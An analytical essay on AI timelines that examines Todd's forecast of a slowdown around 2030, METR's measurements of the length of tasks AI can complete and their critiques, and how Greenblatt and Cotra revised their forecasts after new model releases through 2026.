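The supply of researchers will probably last longest. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. At that rate, it would have 30,000 in 2029 and 300,000 in 2033. Many of these employees sell or support products, so the number who improve AI is smaller and hard to estimate. The growth matters because discoveries get harder to make, so steady progress takes more and more people. Todd expects the field to find enough researchers until the end of the decade, then to struggle in the early 2030s.

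### Why the probability bunches before 2030

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 15% chance of arriving in each year from 2026 to 2030, provided it hasn't arrived already, and a 5% chance in each year after that. The chance that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030 is 0.85^5, or 44%, so the chance that it has is 56%. The next five years add only 10 percentage points.

| By the end of | Yearly chance falls to 5% after 2030 | Yearly chance stays at 15% |
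| --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 39% | 39% |
| 2030 | 56% | 56% |
| 2035 | 66% | 80% |
| 2040 | 73% | 91% |

Slower growth in the inputs implies roughly this drop in the yearly chance of AGI, from 15% to 5%. This assumes that nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, and that each further tenfold increase has about the same chance of being enough. When effective compute grows twelvefold a year, developers achieve slightly more than one tenfold increase each year. If computing power and algorithms each improve by only 50% a year, effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes about three years. The yearly chance therefore falls to about a third of what it was.

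This forecast has its median in 2030. If 2030 ends without AGI, half of the remaining probability lies beyond 2043, so the median moves back fourteen years, to 2044. An ordinary forecast slips by only a year or so when a year passes without the milestone. A real slowdown would be more gradual and would spread the change over several years, but anyone who accepts Todd's argument should be ready to move their date back a long way in the early 2030s.

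It is less clear how severe the slowdown would be. *Slowdown After 2028* makes a similar argument and projects that training computation would grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so repeating the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. Todd wrote in 2025 that if growth fell from threefold to 50% a year, another advance as large as GPT-4's over GPT-3 would take more than 14 years, up from two and a half. The 14-year figure looks like a mistake, because growing by 50% a year takes 2.7 times as long as tripling every year to reach the same total, which would make it about 7 years. The 2026 version is closer to this, estimating that two years of progress would take five to seven if growth in both computing power and staff slows dramatically.

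### Ways past the limits

Algorithms might keep improving at the same pace even if growth in computing power slows. If they still made computation go three times further each year while computing power grew by only 50%, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year. In the example above, the yearly chance after 2030 would then be about 9% rather than 5%, and the years from 2031 to 2035 would add 17 points instead of 10. Todd replies that researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the two would slow together. He is probably right that algorithmic progress would slow. But computing power would still be growing, and nobody has measured well how much algorithmic progress depends on it, so the 5% figure may be too low.

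AI could also do the research. In 2025, Todd suggested that a feedback loop might begin once AI made a research team more than twice as productive, because that is like doubling the number of researchers. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic employees now report a fourfold speed-up in coding in company surveys, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. But coding is only part of the job. If it takes up half the work time, a fourfold speed-up in coding makes the whole job 1.6 times faster, and a tenfold speed-up makes it only 1.8 times faster. The AI Futures Project's November estimate was that AI made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times faster, which suggests that the company is already near or past Todd's threshold.

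This is the most serious challenge to the forecast of a slowdown around 2030, and Todd includes it as one of his two outcomes. Automating research relieves the shortage of researchers much more than the shortage of chips. A company with a million automated researchers still has to run them on the same hardware it needs for experiments and paying customers.

Revenue might pay for the next round of growth. OpenAI, Anthropic and their closest competitors were earning about $100 billion a year by autumn 2026. Their revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. If it only tripled each year from then on, it would reach $10 trillion around the end of 2030. If training costs also tripled each year, they would stay at the same share of revenue, and the $81 billion run would be no harder to afford than the $1 billion one was.

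Todd thought in 2025 that revenue on that scale would almost require AGI, which makes the reply partly circular. But AI well short of AGI could plausibly earn $1 trillion or $2 trillion by automating programming and other office work, which would pay for at least one more large expansion. Money would then stop being the limit before 2030, and the timing of a slowdown would depend mainly on how fast ASML and TSMC can expand.

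AI could also stall because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and much of what people do at work is vague, takes months and depends on knowing the organization. If AI stays poor at such work, AI companies will have little left to sell once the checkable tasks are automated. Revenue and investment would then level off. 80,000 Hours calls this the strongest case against impressive progress by 2030. The main evidence against it is that METR has found similar rates of improvement on its messier tasks, though AI is still worse at them.

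### How Todd graded his own expectations

In October, Todd reviewed his March 2025 expectations for the end of 2026 and judged that about three were on track and three or four had been too slow. He had also written that the next leap, after 2026, might take AI beyond human-level problem solving, which has arguably already happened in mathematics.

Todd's largest measurable error was on task length. He expected AI to manage tasks that take a person about six hours by the end of 2026, but by September of that year it could do tasks that take more than 16. His figure essentially matched the trend up to the end of 2024, when task length was doubling every seven months. At that rate, his starting point of 30 minutes at the end of 2024 grows to about five and a half hours in two years. Task length has since doubled every four months, which would bring it to 32 hours over the same period.

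His formal forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he joined the LEAP panel and predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already scored 53% at the end of 2025. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by December 2027. By his account, AI seems to have done so in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

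Todd gives several reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and he gave too little weight to further acceleration. He also misjudged how scores rise. On a steady exponential trend, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%, but he had treated a rise from 10% to 12% as the equivalent step. In mathematics, he had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

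Revenue is the one number that may turn out too high. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion a year, about twice what they were earning in the autumn. Revenue may matter more to his larger argument than the test scores do, because the companies need it to pay for computing power in 2029 and 2030.

None of this tests the claim that growth will slow between 2028 and 2032, but it complicates the link between inputs and progress, since AI improved faster after 2024 even as growth in the chip supply fell by more than half. Some of that faster improvement came from shifting computation into reinforcement learning, which companies can't do again. But if researchers keep finding other ways to get more out of each chip, a chip shortage around 2030 will slow AI progress less than Todd expects.

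His probabilities have changed less than his view of the pace. In March 2025 he put the chance of transformative AI by around 2030 at roughly 50%, or anywhere from 30% to 80% depending on the day. In October 2026, assuming no major pause, he gave 40% to it arriving in the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He said these numbers could easily move by 25 points from one day to the next, so the difference between 50% and 40% means very little.

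## METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

Todd's forecast of six-hour tasks by the end of 2026 essentially extended a trend that METR had measured. METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a month, with a 50% success rate, sometime between late 2028 and early 2031. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave a slightly wider range, from mid-2028 to mid-2031, in a revised version titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which includes OpenAI's newer model o3.

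Researchers, engineers and business people have often reposted METR's chart, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Part of its appeal is that anyone can extend the line and read off a year, which is currently 2027.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking it. Software scores every task.

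METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. It collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

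Each AI then attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. To summarize hundreds of these results in one number, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks toward 0% on very long ones:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) equals one half when x is zero, so the predicted success rate is 50% when a task is as long as the horizon. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Its curve predicts it will complete about 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

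The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where each doubling has the same height, and draw a straight line through the points. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together and leave the slope roughly the same.

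A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success is about even across two-hour tasks as a group but varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts new measurements. Someone who knows which kind of task they have can therefore predict the outcome much better than the horizon alone would allow.

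Few employers would accept a 50% success rate, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. The gap can be much wider for individual models. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores whether the gap could arise because an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of a task. If so, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. An AI with a five-hour 50% horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of around four minutes or less. The 80% horizons METR measures are less than a third of the 50% horizons, probably because AI finds some tasks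 of a given length much harder than others. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because this would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

### From a doubling time to a year

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster needs the present horizon, the target and the doubling time:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings still to come. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours. A working month is 167 hours, or 33.4 times as long, and log₂(33.4) is 5.06. AI therefore needed just over five more doublings. Counting from the middle of that November gives these dates:

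| Doubling time | Time needed at 50% success | A month-long task at 50% | A month-long task at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 35 months | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| 4 months | 20 months | July 2027 | End of April 2028 |
| 3.6 months | 18 months | Late May 2027 | Early February 2028 |

The last column assumes that the 80% horizon stays five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which adds 2.3 doublings. If the gap were as wide as in METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6, it would add 3.8 doublings, and the earliest date in that column would move to July 2028. METR's data can fairly be read as predicting that AI will do month-long tasks in 2027 or in 2030, depending on the success rate and the doubling time.

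Errors in the starting point shift the forecast date surprisingly little. If METR had overestimated the horizon of Opus 4.5 by a factor of two, AI would need one more doubling, which takes four months on the middle trend. Kwa and colleagues considered the case where all their horizons were wrong by a factor of ten. That would be 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. Changing the doubling time from seven months to four moves the date by 15 months, so disagreement over the year is mostly about the doubling time.

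The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. METR defends this assumption on the grounds that an exponential trend fit the data up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has not visibly slowed, and until it does, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The shortages of chips and money that Todd expects around 2030 would come too late to affect the 2027 dates, but they could easily delay the 80% milestone on the seven-month trend.

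A month-long task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Completing a month's worth of small, unrelated tickets would therefore not show that an AI had reached the milestone.

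### Larger task suites and faster growth

By the end of 2025, the best models could complete most of METR's tasks, which made it hard to measure how capable those models were. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

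The new suite gave tighter estimates for the best models and a faster recent trend:

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about the same |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The longest trend barely changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. The faster growth since 2023 comes from changed estimates of existing models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. For a target five doublings away, replacing the doubling time of 165 days with version 1.1's 131 days brings the forecast date forward by almost six months, even without results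 from any new models.

The larger suite was useful for only a few months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours after correcting a mistake in the curve-fitting. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the current pace. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

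METR's next update, on 20 November 2026, added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

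| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
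| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | Faisal gives none |

The November update mainly adds evidence that the fast trend has lasted. Its figure of 3.6 months is much shorter than the original seven, but it doesn't show a new acceleration in 2026, because version 1.1 had already given 89 days, or 2.9 months, for the period since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mistakenly gives four months, instead of seven, as the finding of the original chart.

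The update also narrows the range of projected dates for the milestone itself. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, a working month is about two doublings away. AI would reach it in mid-April 2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or in November 2027 if growth returned to one doubling every seven months. The same two doubling times gave dates 17 months apart when the calculation started from Opus 4.5. Unless growth nearly stops or the estimate for Astra is badly wrong, AI will reach METR's milestone about a year or more before the start of the range that METR published in March 2025.

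### Uncertain human times

The estimate for Astra could be badly wrong, because Faisal reports that most human times in the November suite are themselves estimates. Measuring them is impractical for long tasks, since timing four engineers on a month-long task would take four months of skilled labor, and some of them would fail or give up.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. METR treats each task's length as if it were known exactly, even when it rests on a few attempts or a guess. Including this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. METR also ignores failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by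 a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace, so Astra's milestone date would move from mid-April to late August 2027. ErnestScribbler also worried that stronger engineers may have done the harder tasks, and could not rule it out. These engineers would have finished faster than typical ones, so METR would have understated the lengths of the hardest tasks, and its trend would understate how fast the best models' horizons are growing.

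METR's curve assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at Berkeley, reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on all 228 tasks without this assumption. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. An AI can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, but needs a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to five hours.

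They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding casts some doubt on the fastest estimates of the growth rate. The leading models crossed the flat stretch in 2024, so part of the rapid growth since then may come from the tasks rather than the models. After the flat stretch, the horizon rose from two hours for o3 in April 2025 to 40 hours for Astra in September 2026, which is 4.3 doublings in about 16.5 months, or one every 3.8 months. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different task suites, but it suggests that the flat stretch explains little of the current pace.

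METR timed people who had no previous experience with the code, much like a new employee or a freelancer, so a one-month horizon means a month of a newcomer's work. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it, and the AIs' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, work that takes a contractor a 167-hour month could take someone who knows the project as little as 9 to 33 hours. METR likewise says that an eight-hour horizon means roughly a day of a newcomer's work. After reaching a one-month horizon by METR's measure, AI would need a further 2.3 to 4.2 doublings to match a month of an experienced maintainer's work, which would take 8 to 15 months at the current pace.

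### Passing the test and doing the job

METR's automatic scoring measures whether work passes a test, but work that passes can still be unusable. Software maintainers have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. METR itself found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

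METR's trend may also overstate AI progress in general because its tasks are scored automatically. AI companies have been using reinforcement learning to train their models on problems that, like METR's tasks, have checkable answers. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that the speed-up may not be general.

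METR's reply distinguishes the level of a trend from its slope. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working or resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. METR later found exponential growth in other fields too, though with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the slopes are the same everywhere, messy work lags by a fixed number of months.

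The latest challenge to that reply comes from AI companies' own data. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the jobs its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate horizons on real work at 80% success. Faisal reports the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

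If the task length doubles every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months. An 18-month delay would be a serious correction to a forecast, but month-long real tasks would still be only a few years away. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. If that continued, the delay would get longer every year, and no fixed adjustment to METR's date would be enough.

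Four months of data from one company is weak support for that conclusion. Employees also tend to hand over messier jobs as the models improve, which would hold down the internal horizon even if the models were improving at every kind of job. And Naam compares real work with horizons extrapolated from other benchmark scores, rather than with METR's own measurements of the same models. The size of the gap is harder to dismiss, and is a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as a forecast of how long an AI can work unsupervised in an office.

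### Work that depends on judgment

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues noticed that AIs struggled when they had no clear feedback on their progress or had to seek out information they hadn't been given. Choosing a research direction is an extreme case, since the researcher may not learn for months whether the choice was good. METR therefore included in the November update tasks that depend on judgment and that no program can score.

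One task was to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Staff scored the designs and judged none good enough to use. In another task, the AIs rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is often skeptical of benchmark results, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and told *MIT Technology Review* that the models' failures did not surprise him, according to Newsroom America.

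AI with weak judgment can still speed up research while people make the important choices, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found such a speed-up. But a company that wanted to replace its researchers would need AI that can decide which experiments are worth running. AI could reach a time horizon of a month on METR's checkable tasks in 2027 and still be unable to make those decisions.

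The judgment scores are improving. A year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations. It now rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", although its staff still would not use the designs. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, said they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Two grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time, so METR's formula gives no year for research judgment.

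## Two forecasters revise after GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, each wrote down expectations about METR's time horizons and revised them soon after a major release. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Greenblatt thought AI research was less likely to be fully automated by 2029. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Cotra decided her expectations had been much too conservative. Both models were on or above METR's long-run trend, so the trend alone can't explain why the forecasters moved in opposite directions.

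### Why faster progress lowered Greenblatt's odds

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw good reasons to expect very fast progress that year. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and beginning training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He thought AI might have an 8-hour horizon at 50% success by August if those efforts went well.

GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. By that measure progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, yet he lowered both of his main probabilities:

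| Stated | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | By the start of 2033 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 50% |
| August 2025 | 15% | 45% |
| April 2026 | About 26% | Not given |

Greenblatt had given real weight to progress much faster than the historical rate, so that rate was the wrong comparison. An 8-hour horizon would have been 1.8 doublings beyond GPT-5's, or about ten months of progress at the pace he now expected. He also suspected that even the 135-day figure overstated the underlying pace, because the data fit a one-time jump when o3 came out in April, followed by growth close to the old rate. He settled on a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years.

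That pace left little chance of full automation before 2029. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Reaching month-long tasks from there takes almost nine doublings, or four years at 170 days each, which gives a date of August 2029. AI could reach month-long tasks by the start of 2028 only if the doubling time averaged 96 days, and Greenblatt gave this about a 25% chance. He thought that after AI could do month-long benchmark tasks, full automation of research engineering would probably take around two more years, and the rest of AI research another 3 to 18 months.

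Adding up the median times for these steps gives a date between November 2031 and February 2033. Greenblatt's median was a little later than that range, as one should expect. Each step could take far longer than its median but can't take less than zero time, so the median for the whole chain is later than the sum of the medians.

Greenblatt took ten percentage points away from the years before 2029 and moved five to the next four years and five to 2033 or later. His longer-range forecast changed less because GPT-5 was also evidence against AI progress levelling off soon after GPT-4. Steady, fairly fast growth makes both an explosion in the next three years and a long stall less likely. He considered whether this should raise his figure for 2033, but thought the lack of a jump mattered more.

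One reader asked whether Greenblatt was over-reacting to a single model. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, in which case its horizon would be weak evidence of how good a model the company could build. Greenblatt could partly answer this, because he was judging eight months of releases from several companies. But he had also treated GPT-5's apparently modest pretraining as some evidence that OpenAI expected little benefit from more pretraining. I think the reader's explanation for it has held up better.

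 By April 2026 he expected companies to expand pretraining substantially that year, with large returns.

### One surprise, then another

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, more than twice that of GPT-5, released three and a half months earlier. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 surprised Greenblatt, but he didn't think two good models justified much of a revision, since some releases are bound to be larger jumps than others. Opus 4.6 then exceeded his expectations as well.

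Suppose a forecaster gives a fast trend a 25% chance, and each above-trend model is twice as likely if the fast trend is real. One such model raises the probability to 40%, a second to 57% and a third to 73%, provided the results are independent. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came from the same company less than three months apart and probably share much of their training, so Opus 4.6 should raise the probability by less than an independent result would.

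In April, Redwood Research published Greenblatt's new estimate of about a 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028. This matched his original figure, but with less than three years left instead of four. If the chance is spread evenly over the remaining time, his first forecast implied about 7% a year and the new one about 10%. He also gave a median of early 2031 for a slightly easier milestone, at which an AI company would be better off firing all its human AI researchers than going back to the AI of 2020.

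His August revision was still defensible on what he knew at the time. Forecasters who respond properly to evidence will sometimes reverse themselves, and he moved only ten points on eight months of data. The public reaction to GPT-5 was much less measured. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that people treated the model as a flop although it was on the existing trend. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" that October and thought they needed another decade, then changed his mind within two months.

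### Cotra's 24 hours

Cotra published her forecast on 14 January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of almost five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth looked faster, but she wasn't sure it was, so she raised the figure to 24 hours.

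Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. With ten months of the year left, a four-month doubling time allows 2.5 more doublings, and 12 × 2^2.5 is about 68 hours. The same calculation with other doubling times gives these horizons for the end of 2026:

| Doubling time | Starting from Opus 4.5 | Starting from Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 18 hours | 32 hours |
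| 5.7 months | 24 hours | 40 hours |
| 4 months | 47 hours | 68 hours |
| 3.6 months | 61 hours | 82 hours |

Her median required the horizon to double only once in ten months, slower than any trend METR had found. Even the old trend of doubling every seven months now led to a horizon of 32 hours.

The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain. If the true figure was 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's 95% interval, a four-month doubling time would lead to 30 hours by the end of the year, well within Cotra's original range. Cotra didn't take the number literally, and her March post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives more direct evidence. METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. AI agents had also built an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, projects that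 would take one person weeks or months. She now guessed that AI would have a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it. That requires a doubling time of 3.3 months or less.

### Averaging an old trend with a new one

Cotra's January median implies a doubling time of 5.7 months, between the seven months of the long-run trend and the roughly four months of the recent one. Todd often made the same compromise. Choosing a rate between the two is natural when nobody knows whether the change of pace will last, but the resulting forecast matches neither trend.

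Keeping the two trends separate and giving each a probability works better. Starting from Opus 4.5, the slow trend leads to 18 hours and the fast trend to 47 hours. If Cotra thought the fast trend had a 40% chance of holding, and that the result would then exceed its central estimate half the time, she should have given a 20% chance to more than 47 hours. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours. Her median could reasonably have stayed near 24 hours, but the upper end of her range was too low for someone who took the fast trend seriously.

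New measurements undercut the January forecast even before Opus 4.6 came out. About two weeks after she published it, METR used a larger task suite to estimate that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days. The central projection from that trend was almost exactly 40 hours, which had been her 80th percentile.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a new trend must continue. *METR Time Horizons* calculated early in 2026 that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. That was a sensible reason to expect a slowdown, and reinforcement learning now uses more than half of training computation. But the pace METR reported in November was still a doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year.

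### How the two forecasts compare with November's results

METR's November update estimated the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, Astra matched the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast almost four months before the end of the year. A four-month doubling time starting from Opus 4.6 would also reach that level after seven months.

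Her January forecast was about the longest horizon METR *reports* by 31 December. Unless METR publishes a longer one this month, the result will be around 40 hours, a mild miss, since she had given roughly a one-in-five chance to anything longer. Her March guess would then look too high, but it was about what AI could really do at the end of December, and four more months of growth at METR's latest pace would take the horizon to about 85 hours.

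The measurement is too uncertain to show which forecast was better. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Greenblatt faced a smaller version of this problem when METR later changed its tasks and raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to 3.6 hours. That correction equals three and a half months of progress at the pace he expected. It would have made his August revision smaller but not reversed it, because 3.6 hours is still less than half of 8 hours.

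In her other forecasts, Cotra overestimated progress in 2025 on nearly every benchmark she forecast but underestimated AI companies' annualized revenue, predicting $17 billion when the figure was $30.5 billion. For December 2026 she forecast $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, which looks reasonable given what the leading companies were earning this autumn.

### Faster progress on one kind of task

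In 2026, Greenblatt was most surprised by how AI performed on large software projects whose results are easy to check. An AI can write tests for such a project, run them, fix what fails and repeat this for days. Bad decisions rarely ruin the result, because the tests expose them. Easy checking also lets companies train models on this kind of work.

He tried this with a team of AI agents. On two software projects that would take a person between 3 and 30 years, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work after an hour or two of his guidance. On a difficult AI research problem, they made between a few days and slightly more than a week of progress. They were poor at finding ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

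This is why he raised his probability of full automation to only 26% after seeing AI do months of work. Some parts of AI research, such as building internal tools or writing a faster version of an experiment that someone has already specified, resemble the software projects. Much of the rest requires expensive experiments or good judgment, and he thought AI's judgment was improving considerably more slowly. He still thought the software results were relevant, partly because very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could speed up a lot of research.

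Cotra more than quadrupled her forecast for the time horizon but left her probability of near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. She counts research as nearly fully automated if firing all the technical staff would slow the leading company's progress by less than 25%, a looser threshold than Greenblatt's of about 5%. Other forecasters had told her that 10% was a little high, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right to her again.

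She did think that an AI that reliably does 80-hour software tasks might manage projects of any size by assigning pieces to copies of itself, because a month-long project usually breaks down into shorter pieces. Time horizons would then grow faster than exponentially. She doubted this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months and require a good understanding of the whole.

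In January, she listed things AI probably still wouldn't do by the end of the year, including writing a publishable paper for a top mathematics journal and organizing a 100-guest wedding. AI progressed much faster in mathematics than she expected. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry without using mathematical software. Progress in practical organization has been slower. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where an AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but sometimes failed to order food. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

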